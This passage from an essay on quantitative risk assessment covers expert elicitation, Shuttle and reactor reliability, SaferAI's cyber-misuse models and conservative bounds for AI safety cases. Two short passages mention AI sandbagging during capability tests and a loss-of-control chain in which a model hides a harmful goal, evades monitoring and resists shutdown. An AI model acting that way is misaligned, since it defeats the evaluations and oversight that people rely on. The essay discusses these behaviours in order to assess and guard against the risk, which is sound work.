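| Ben | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0% |
| Carla | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 14% |

Ben's ranges are narrow, but they missed eight true answers when they should have missed two. Carla's ranges are so wide that they missed none, which makes them somewhat less accurate and much less informative.

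Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05. They also compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally. To make the test fair, they calculated the performance weights from about 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

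Accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (an average score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights), so the improvement came from narrower ranges. Both scores are close to 0.5, the average that perfect calibration would give, so accepting slightly lower accuracy for narrower ranges looks reasonable for most purposes. A safety assessor might still prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the dangerous values.

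Some experts score well because they are better at judging their own uncertainty, not only because they are lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 studies by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Identifying the better experts takes many questions, though. In a study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to 100% depending on which 13 of the questions the analysts used.

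### The Space Shuttle

NASA's early estimates for the Space Shuttle show how widely informal judgements can differ. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

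Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA had relevant records from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set these records aside because the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This reversed the burden of proof by treating the need for safety as evidence that the vehicle was safe.

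NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right throughout, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been.

The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights as well. In 2011 a NASA analyst, Teri Hamlin, used the shuttle's final risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at earlier dates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays slightly different figures from a newspaper report: 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, which ended with *Challenger*,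 and 1 in 90 by 2011. These hindsight estimates may be somewhat high, since at 1 in 10 per flight NASA would have had about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after the accidents had shown engineers where most of it came from. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*'s last flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have given at the time. By that estimate, a PRA would have shown that the managers' figure was absurd but missed about four-fifths of the risk. A formal elicitation would have recorded the gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates, but it could hardly have supplied knowledge that neither group had.

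### Calibration without feedback

Colson and Cooke point out in *Expert Elicitation* that experts' accuracy is hard to measure because people turn to experts when other data do not exist. After a few hundred forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, a weather forecaster can check whether it rained about 30% of the time and adjust, but someone who estimates the chance that a reactor vessel will burst has no such record to check against.

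The classical model addresses this by testing experts on related questions, but the tests described above only compare some calibration questions with others. Colson and Cooke accept in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a true test on new data is rarely possible. Cooke and colleagues concede that their results might not extend to the real questions if experts' scores depended on something specific to the calibration questions.

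Calibration questions also don't test the very small probabilities that matter for a catastrophe. Twenty questions can show whether an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they give almost no evidence of whether "one in a million" should have been "one in ten thousand". Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000, when the true probability is 1 in 100. There is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the expert's estimates will look sound.

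Direct evidence on remote events is limited and mixed. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but had no advantage at predicting changes to national borders.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can also be checked, because many were for dates that have now passed. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several standard tests. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool AI systems.

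The following year the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions about world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters made a large error about AI despite their general skill, and the specialists, who did better, had also thought the result unlikely.

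Participants in the same tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. When the organisers later scored the short-term forecasts, they found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their views on extinction. The short-term results therefore gave little reason to prefer one group's estimate over the other's.

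Experts have also erred in the other direction. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The wording of a question can also affect experts' answers more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

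These errors affect safety cases for AI. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on a forecast that the model will stay below dangerous levels of ability. If forecasters underestimate progress, as they mostly have in recent years, the forecast will make the model seem safer than it is.

### Asking about the steps

Defenders of elicitation can reply that nobody should ask experts for the probability of the final catastrophe. The NRC's panels estimated quantities such as the strength of a containment building or the amount of hydrogen a melting core would produce, and analysts then used event trees to calculate the chance of an accident that would kill thousands of people. The experts had seen experiments on similar materials and could run calculations, so these questions were much closer to their experience.

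Researchers can also check some of these expert estimates with experiments, without waiting for an accident. One NRC panel estimated how far the pressure in the containment would rise if molten fuel broke out of the reactor vessel. Experimenters at Sandia and Argonne national laboratories later drove molten material into scale models of containment buildings and measured the pressure rise.

This is a good but incomplete reply, because small errors can multiply into a large one. If an accident needs five steps and a panel gives each step half its true probability, the calculated risk is 32 times too low. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about five. Experts with the same training and employers are likely to share some of their errors, which is a practical reason for the NRC's insistence on mixed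 panels.

A panel also cannot estimate a step that nobody has thought to include. Much of the risk that shuttle engineers missed lay in interactions between parts, such as foam from the fuel tank striking the wing. An expert asked about the foam and the wing separately could have answered both questions well without anyone learning that the foam could destroy the wing.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the step-by-step approach to AI misuse. They explore using language models in place of scarce experts, but acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to check the results against. Some of the steps do have records, such as how often criminals already succeed at a given kind of attack. Experts have far less evidence for estimating how much a new model would change that rate.

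## Calculating AI misuse risk from scenarios and expert estimates

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, think AI developers should calculate risk the way reactor engineers do. Developers now test what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say it could cause severe harm. This approach doesn't estimate how much harm to expect or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output.

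*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who could use AI chatbots with novices who had only the internet. The chatbot group did better on nearly all the tasks and also beat specialists on several tests. But Scale AI, which published the study, notes that everything took place on a screen. Calculating the risk from these results still requires estimates of how many of these novices could do the work in a laboratory, how many people would want to try, and how many would die if an attempt succeeded.

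SaferAI published a method for making such estimates in December 2025, along with models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares the work to the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC disowned that study's overall figure within four years, but the study drew attention to small leaks and human error. SaferAI expects its first numbers to be wrong too, and hopes that publishing every assumption will let critics correct them.

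### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The method treats the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as a product:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The first step is to choose the attacks. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They drop the implausible ones and favour those that criminals already use, which leaves nine for the cyber work.

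Next they split the probability of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, as at an "and" gate in a fault tree. They estimate every number for a world without useful AI, using police figures, industry surveys and past cases, and a specialist checks the estimates. To test this check, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though they tested only one reviewer.

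The risk calculation measures AI ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SaferAI chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them. It ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each set. For each chosen task, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty and nothing much harder. They then estimate, for instance, the chance that a criminal gang using this model could break into a company's network. The estimates form a curve from benchmark score to probability, so a developer can use a new model's score to look up the probability without consulting the experts again.

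Finally, the researchers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

### A worked case: ransomware against smaller firms

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the full inputs for one of the nine attacks. In this attack, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copies their files and encrypts their systems. The gang then demands money to unlock the systems and keep the files private.

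To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers start with the roughly 700 groups and individuals that rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, and that 40% of the ones attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in through unpatched software, which leaves roughly ten gangs, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

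Attempts are harder to estimate because criminals don't publicize failed attacks. The researchers estimated about 150 attempts a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher estimates both assume that about 10% of attacks succeed, but the success rate is one of the quantities the model is supposed to estimate.

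The table gives the researchers' estimates for each stage without AI. It also gives the most likely values with the best models of October 2025 and with a future model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The experts did not re-estimate stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The bottom row is the product of the most likely values.

| Stage | Without AI (90% range) | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
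|---|---|---|---|
| Get in through unpatched software | 60% (25–90%) | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% | 82% |
| Map the network | 85% (70–95%) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Spread to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% | 71% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% (75–95%) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Keep remote control | 90% (80–100%) | unchanged | unchanged |
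| Copy the files out | 85% (70–90%) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% (60–90%) | 82% | 84% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | about 10% | about 13% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of this is the cost of recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. Without AI, the expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

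The researchers could check this figure roughly against the real world. It implies that each gang member takes home around $150,000 a year, which is plausible. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned ransoms at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million a year. Ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024. The agreement is less impressive because the inputs came from similar data, but no such check is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

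The estimates with AI are much less certain. In the simulation, the most likely yearly loss with October 2025 AI is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely loss is $196 million, with a 90% range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. These figures can't be compared with the $102 million above, because multiplying the most likely values gives a different answer from simulating the whole ranges.

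For eight of the nine attacks, the estimates of AI's effect come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented specialists. Human specialists estimated the effect only for the ransomware attack, because each had to give about 50 estimates, twice. Nine of the 43 invited took part. On ransomware, the simulated and human experts mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times larger. The published dollar figures for risk with AI may therefore be far too low.

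The simulated experts also gave some odd answers. In the table, running malicious code becomes slightly harder with the better AI. For two of the nine attacks, espionage by a top state agency and ransomware against large firms, the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original experts, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. They advise against using any of the numbers for decisions yet.

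### Biological misuse, and a model from 2026

Work on biology has mostly skipped the detailed stages. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts test results into changes in risk. For example, he considers how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

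Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts directly for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability. Most expected those abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but a test in 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already had at least one of them.

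Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which of the two probabilities is right, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Laboratory skill is also hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that much of it is tacit knowledge, which makes it difficult to set a credible baseline or determine how much AI adds.

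Another problem is that SaferAI's method needs benchmarks that current models can't yet pass, because otherwise the scores stop distinguishing one model from the next. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that scores on the public biology tests developers report had all quickly reached a ceiling, with unclear implications for the actual risk.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried the same general approach on both hacking and biology in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. To compare different AI companies' thresholds on a common measure, they estimated the extra yearly harm a model would cause and adjusted the estimate for how the company releases it. A model that anyone can download, for instance, may get a higher figure than one available only through the company's servers.

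For hacking, they produced a calculation using illustrative attack volumes, success rates and release adjustments that they chose themselves. Their baseline of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide is also uncertain. The estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that the method depends heavily on having a record of similar crimes.

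### When the estimates are wrong together

In the discussion under their post, SaferAI's researchers describe the independence of all the parameters in their models as a limiting assumption. This is less of a problem for the stages, because experts estimate the probability of each one assuming that the gang has completed the one before. Multiplying those probabilities is valid even when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. The bigger danger is that the estimates share an error.

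Five of the ransomware stages depend on experts' views of what AI can do, so if the experts estimate each stage's chance of success at twice its true value, the result is again 32 times too high. An underestimate can't be as large here, because no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time. Even if all five were certain to succeed, the attack's success rate would rise only ninefold, from 6.4% to about 59%. Most catastrophe scenarios are chains of unlikely stages, so their risk can be underestimated by much more.

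Experts could easily make this kind of error, since every estimate that involves AI starts from an interpretation of a benchmark score. An expert who thinks puzzle-solving carries over poorly to real hacking will tend to give low answers at every stage. The score itself may also be too low, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do or because the model may hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the AI version of a common-cause failure, since it would lower the estimates in all the risk models at once. Murray and colleagues accept that it would have this effect and that its probability would matter more than any other number.

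The simulation captures only part of this. It takes all its values from one expert at a time, which preserves the effect of an expert being pessimistic throughout. But it can't represent a mistake that all the experts make, and it draws each number separately within an expert's ranges, so the final range can be too narrow. Suppose three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Their product could be off by a factor of about seven either way if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 27 if all three go wrong together.

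### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Criminals attack more often when attacks are more profitable, whereas a valve's failure rate doesn't depend on whether anyone profits. Suppose AI is equally likely to help little, so that 5 gangs attack with a 2% success rate, or to help a lot, so that 15 gangs attack with a 10% success rate. If each gang attacks once, multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives 10 × 6%, or 0.6 expected successes. The correct figure is 0.8, a third higher, because more gangs attack when attacks are more likely to succeed.

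Defenders can lower the risk, since firms that lose money to hackers spend more on security and AI can help them find their own weak points first. SaferAI leaves most of this out of its models, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt new tools faster. It also assumes that criminals can get round an AI company's safeguards, although Murray and colleagues say the models could include another factor for the chance that criminals fail.

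Police action can also make a baseline outdated quickly. The ransomware operation LockBit collected an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023. Police disrupted it in February 2024, and its affiliates' average payout was about $30,000 that year and $5,000 in 2025. A model that used the earlier figure would have overestimated payouts about tenfold by 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI.

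AI models change quickly too. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The curve from score to risk should help, since experts have already given estimates for higher scores. But the curve stops at a score of 100%, and it misses abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. A new round of human estimates for a single attack can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and by then a developer may be close to releasing its next model.

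### Asking about stages or asking for the total

A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* proposed the simpler approach of describing the new model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them how much damage it will do in a year. He thought their answer would be more accurate, because they could allow for richer criminals, better defences and government intervention without having to fit them into a formula. He also doubted that benchmark scores are much help in predicting the impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

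SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on the answers more readily. Like the NRC's analysts, they cited earlier research to support breaking questions up. An expert asked for a single overall estimate also has to imagine a whole scenario, and two experts may imagine different ones without realising it. Estimating each stage separately also shows where the risk comes from, which helps a defender decide what to fix.

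The critic argued that if experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they disagree about how the stages fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. SaferAI's researchers replied that some of the disagreement about totals may come from people picturing different attacks. But they aren't sure that the accuracy gained on narrow questions remains once the estimates are multiplied together, and they agree that the biggest weakness is probably that their models don't represent change. They could add links between the parameters, but experts would then have to estimate those links as well.

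The critic seems to have the better case on the total, at least for now, because each effect he lists could change it several-fold, but SaferAI is more convincing about finding weak points, which is also where reactor risk assessment first proved useful. The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to correct the models, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

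They have also suggested testing the models by publishing predictions before an experiment that measures how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, or by asking security companies whether attacks have increased as much as a model predicts. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise occurred, that would be strong evidence against the model. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret because AI and crime are both changing.

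### Why hacking suits the method better than loss of control

For fraud and hacking, an analyst can start from what criminals already do without AI and ask what AI changes. In the phishing model, for example, the simulated experts had to judge how much AI improves a fraudulent email, and they could point to its ability to personalise messages and research victims. The analyst can also take the list of stages from past crimes, because investigators have seen real attackers go through them.

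The method is weaker where there are few or no precedents, even within hacking. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of such attacks is zero, and multiplying zero by any improvement still gives zero, so the analyst has to invent a starting figure. Another weakness is that the method estimates average harm, while a safety case for a frontier model is mostly concerned with rare, extreme cases. The researchers warn that experts find it hard to judge how much those cases add to an average.

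SaferAI's method paper lists loss of control over an AI system among the risks the approach should suit, although this risk has no baseline to start from. In the later discussion, the researchers say they are pursuing a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

Disagreement about which stages to include is a deeper problem. A chain might require that a model acquire a harmful goal, hide it during testing, evade monitoring, gain access to money or computers, and resist shutdown. But a model that already runs a company's computers with the owners' approval may not need to gain access to anything, and one that causes harm through a misunderstanding may have nothing to hide. Including an unnecessary stage makes the calculated risk too low, however carefully the experts estimate that stage's probability.

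Counting attempts is no easier, because ten thousand copies of one AI model share the same training and probably the same flaws. Attacks by ten ransomware gangs are at least partly separate trials, since the gangs have different skills and make different mistakes. But if one copy of a model would misbehave in a certain situation, the others probably would too, so multiplying the number of copies by an average rate of misbehaviour would be a poor way to estimate the chance that they all fail at once.

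## Claiming only a cautious upper bound

An assessor who cannot estimate a risk may still be able to say that it is no higher than some figure. A surveyor who doesn't know what load would break a bridge can still post a ten-tonne limit if she has watched much heavier lorries cross it. In a safety case, such a figure is a conservative bound, which holds given what the assessor is willing to assert. Reactor analysts and expert panels need an estimate for every number in a calculation, but an assessor setting a bound can start from one modest statement and take a pessimistic view of everything it leaves open.

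Engineers sometimes choose a cautious upper bound informally. For example, they might be 99% confident that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, but claim only fewer than one in 1,000 and treat that weaker claim as certain in the rest of the safety case. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Their result supports a claim of only about one in 100 here, so the engineers' claim is ten times too strong despite its hundredfold margin.

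### The most pessimistic belief that fits

The assessor asserts only that, with probability 1 - *x*, the true failure probability is no higher than *y*, where *x* is the doubt about the claim. The rest of the safety case needs a single number, the probability that the system fails on its next demand. This is the average of all the failure probabilities the system might have, each weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in it.

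Many sets of beliefs fit the assertion. To get the highest average, assume that the failure probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and that the system fails every time if the claim is false. The average is then

*y*(1 - *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* - *xy*.

No belief that fits the assertion gives a higher figure, so the assessor can use this one elsewhere in the safety case and know that it errs on the side of caution. A few examples show how it behaves:

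| Confidence | Failure probability claimed | Figure the assessor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01099 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01001 |
| 99% | Zero | 0.01 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 10,000 | just under 0.001 |

An assessor with 99% confidence in a claim can't use a figure below one in 100, even if the claim is that the system never fails. The doubt *x* enters the formula in the same way as the claim *y*, so the figure can't be smaller than the doubt. If the claim is one in 10,000, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in it to use a figure of one in 1,000. About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the doubt.

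Bishop and colleagues concluded that the formula is too conservative to be useful when the assessor has only a prior judgement to go on.

### How failure-free operation lowers the bound

Testing lowers the bound quickly, because even one success shows that the system does not fail every time. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the bound is 0.010495 before any testing. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.000573, not far above the original claim.

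The calculation again uses the most pessimistic belief that fits the stated confidence. If the claim is false, the worst case after 50 clean demands is a system that fails about one time in 50. Such a system is bad enough to matter but had roughly a 36% chance of passing the tests. The 1% doubt shrinks to about 0.4%, and it now applies to a system that fails 2% of the time instead of always. For a small doubt *x*, *n* clean demands cut its contribution to the bound from *x* to roughly 0.37*x*/*n*.

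Fifty demands are enough here, instead of thousands, only because the assessor was already 99% confident.

This bound never falls below 0.0005, however long the run without failures. The assessor has said only that the failure probability is probably below 0.0005, so the most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement puts it at exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues thought most real experts would find this too harsh, since almost anyone would lower their estimate after a long enough run of successes. The assessor could add a second statement, such as 20% confidence in a failure probability below 0.00001, but people are poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution.

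A better solution is to give some probability to the system having no faults. Software with a simple job and design, which its developers have partly proved correct mathematically, may have none. An assessor might find it easier to judge how likely that is than to judge whether a complicated program that surely has faults fails less than once in 100,000 demands.

If the same assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is fault-free, the bound after 1,000 clean demands is about 0.00019, compared with 0.000504 without that belief. More clean demands can lower the bound as far as the assessor likes, because a long clean record is what a fault-free system would produce.

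### After a failure

These bounds assume that the system passes every test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out what happens when it fails one. Suppose the assessor has said only that the failure probability is 99% likely to be below 0.0005, and the software fails once and then handles ten million demands correctly. The worst-case probability that it will handle the next demand correctly is still zero.

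This absurd-sounding result follows from how little the assessor asserted. The 99% could all have been belief that the software was fault-free, which the failure has disproved. That leaves only the other 1%, and the assessor has said nothing to exclude software that almost always fails. Such software would be extremely unlikely to succeed ten million times in a row, but the pessimistic belief contains no other possibility.

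Salako and Muhammad say it is misguided to call this bound too conservative, because it can reflect only the beliefs that the assessor was able to justify. An assessor who wants a less conservative bound needs to justify more beliefs. For instance, one who expects good but imperfect software could give some probability to a failure rate between one in a million and one in 10,000. A failure would not rule out that range, and later successes can make it more probable.

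Even this does not always work. Suppose the goal is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. If the upper end of the assessor's range is above about one in 4,600, a single failure puts the goal permanently out of reach. With the range in the last paragraph, recovery is possible but takes many more demands. In one example, the assessor needs 46,861 demands if none fails, 52,320 if one fails and 75,760 if two fail. Under a conventional calculation that starts with every failure probability equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602, 9,229 and 13,855.

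Developers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Earlier research that Salako and Muhammad cite found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

### When success stops being reassuring

Failure-free tests can also lower an assessor's confidence if the results may be linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor also suspects that one success may make the next more likely. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls.

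A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million. If a million tests produce no failures, the system may be far better than anyone aimed for, the tests may be too easy, or the testers may be missing failures. Because the assessor has not claimed that the system is far better than one in 100,000, a problem with the testing becomes the more likely explanation.

Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor believes the system may be fault-free, but it can stop rising. If the assessor gives a 70% chance to a fault-free system and a 5% chance to linked test results, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%, because a clean record of any length fits both a perfect system and tests that cannot reveal a failure. In related work on a reactor protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability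 Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) concluded that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

### Sizewell B

In the early 1990s, before anyone had worked out these formulas, British regulators had to decide how much to claim for critical software. Sizewell B, still Britain's only pressurised water reactor, has two protection systems. The primary system uses computers and covers every type of fault, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system has no computers and covers only the less unlikely faults. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) puts the primary system's software at 100,000 lines of code and describes the hard-wired secondary system as very much simpler.

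The plant's safety case originally needed the primary system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The evidence was extensive but hard to turn into a number. Analysts had examined the code without running it, in the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but could not analyse some of the most complex parts. Testing was intensive, but the mix of test cases did not match the mix of real demands, so the results could not directly support a failure rate.

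Nuclear industry experts could not agree that all this justified a claim of 10<sup>-4</sup> with enough confidence. According to Littlewood, the consensus was that it justified 10<sup>-3</sup>. A review of the wider plant safety case then showed that 10<sup>-3</sup> would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be justified for the simpler secondary system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim of 10<sup>-3</sup> and licensed the reactor.

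Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time seemed to follow the informal pattern, in which people who were reasonably confident in 10<sup>-4</sup> would claim only 10<sup>-3</sup> and treat it as true. By the formula, this required 99.91% confidence in 10<sup>-4</sup>, which the experts had failed to agree on. It was also unclear how confident the assessors were in 10<sup>-3</sup>, or how confident the regulator needed them to be.

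Engineers produced the missing evidence after licensing, by running tests that did represent real demands. May, Hughes and Lunn explain in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (1995) that testers can generate the inputs with a model of the plant, provided the model produces them in realistic proportions. The engineers tested only one of the primary system's four hardware divisions.

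Even a few representative tests would have helped a great deal. An assessor who is only 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 10<sup>-4</sup> starts with an upper bound of about 0.1. Fifty test demands without a failure lower that bound to about 0.0009, which is low enough to support the claim that the regulators accepted.

Accounts differ on what the later tests established. Bishop and colleagues report that the tests supported 10<sup>-3</sup> with high confidence, while Littlewood links them to a run of 46,000 demands without failure, which would support 10<sup>-4</sup> with 99% confidence. The 2009 *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives the claim as 10<sup>-4</sup> for the primary system alone, and as 10<sup>-7</sup> for the two systems together against the most frequent faults. The tests may eventually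 have restored the original figure.

### Claiming that the simple system is perfect

When a secondary system is as simple as Sizewell's, a safety case can also argue from the probability that it contains any fault at all. Littlewood takes this approach because experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, which makes it unsafe to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities.

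If the secondary system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever the primary system does. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most

(probability that the primary fails) × (probability that the secondary is imperfect).

This holds as long as the secondary's imperfection does not make the primary more likely to fail. That assumption is easier to believe than independent failures between two imperfect programs, because the secondary either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the next demand. With a failure probability of 10<sup>-4</sup> for the primary and a 1% chance that the secondary is imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. Showing that by testing the pair would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. The 1% is still a judgement, but engineers can examine a small hard-wired system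 far more thoroughly than 100,000 lines of code.

British regulators have since limited software claims. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives 10<sup>-4</sup> as the best claim that current techniques can justify for a computer-based safety system. It leaves room for a stronger claim if software engineering improves, and recommends that where a plant needs two different safety systems, one should ideally work without computers.

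The following year the French companies EDF and AREVA exceeded that limit when they sought approval for a new reactor, the EPR. They claimed 10<sup>-5</sup> for part of one computer system, 10<sup>-4</sup> for another and 10<sup>-9</sup> for the combination. HSE thought the individual claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Weakening them would have brought the calculated risk close to or above the regulator's limits. The companies proposed weaker claims for the software and a backup system without computers, much the same solution as at Sizewell.

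### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The Sizewell experts doubted a claim about a machine, but the same problem arises when people doubt an argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In *Probing the Improbable* they point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

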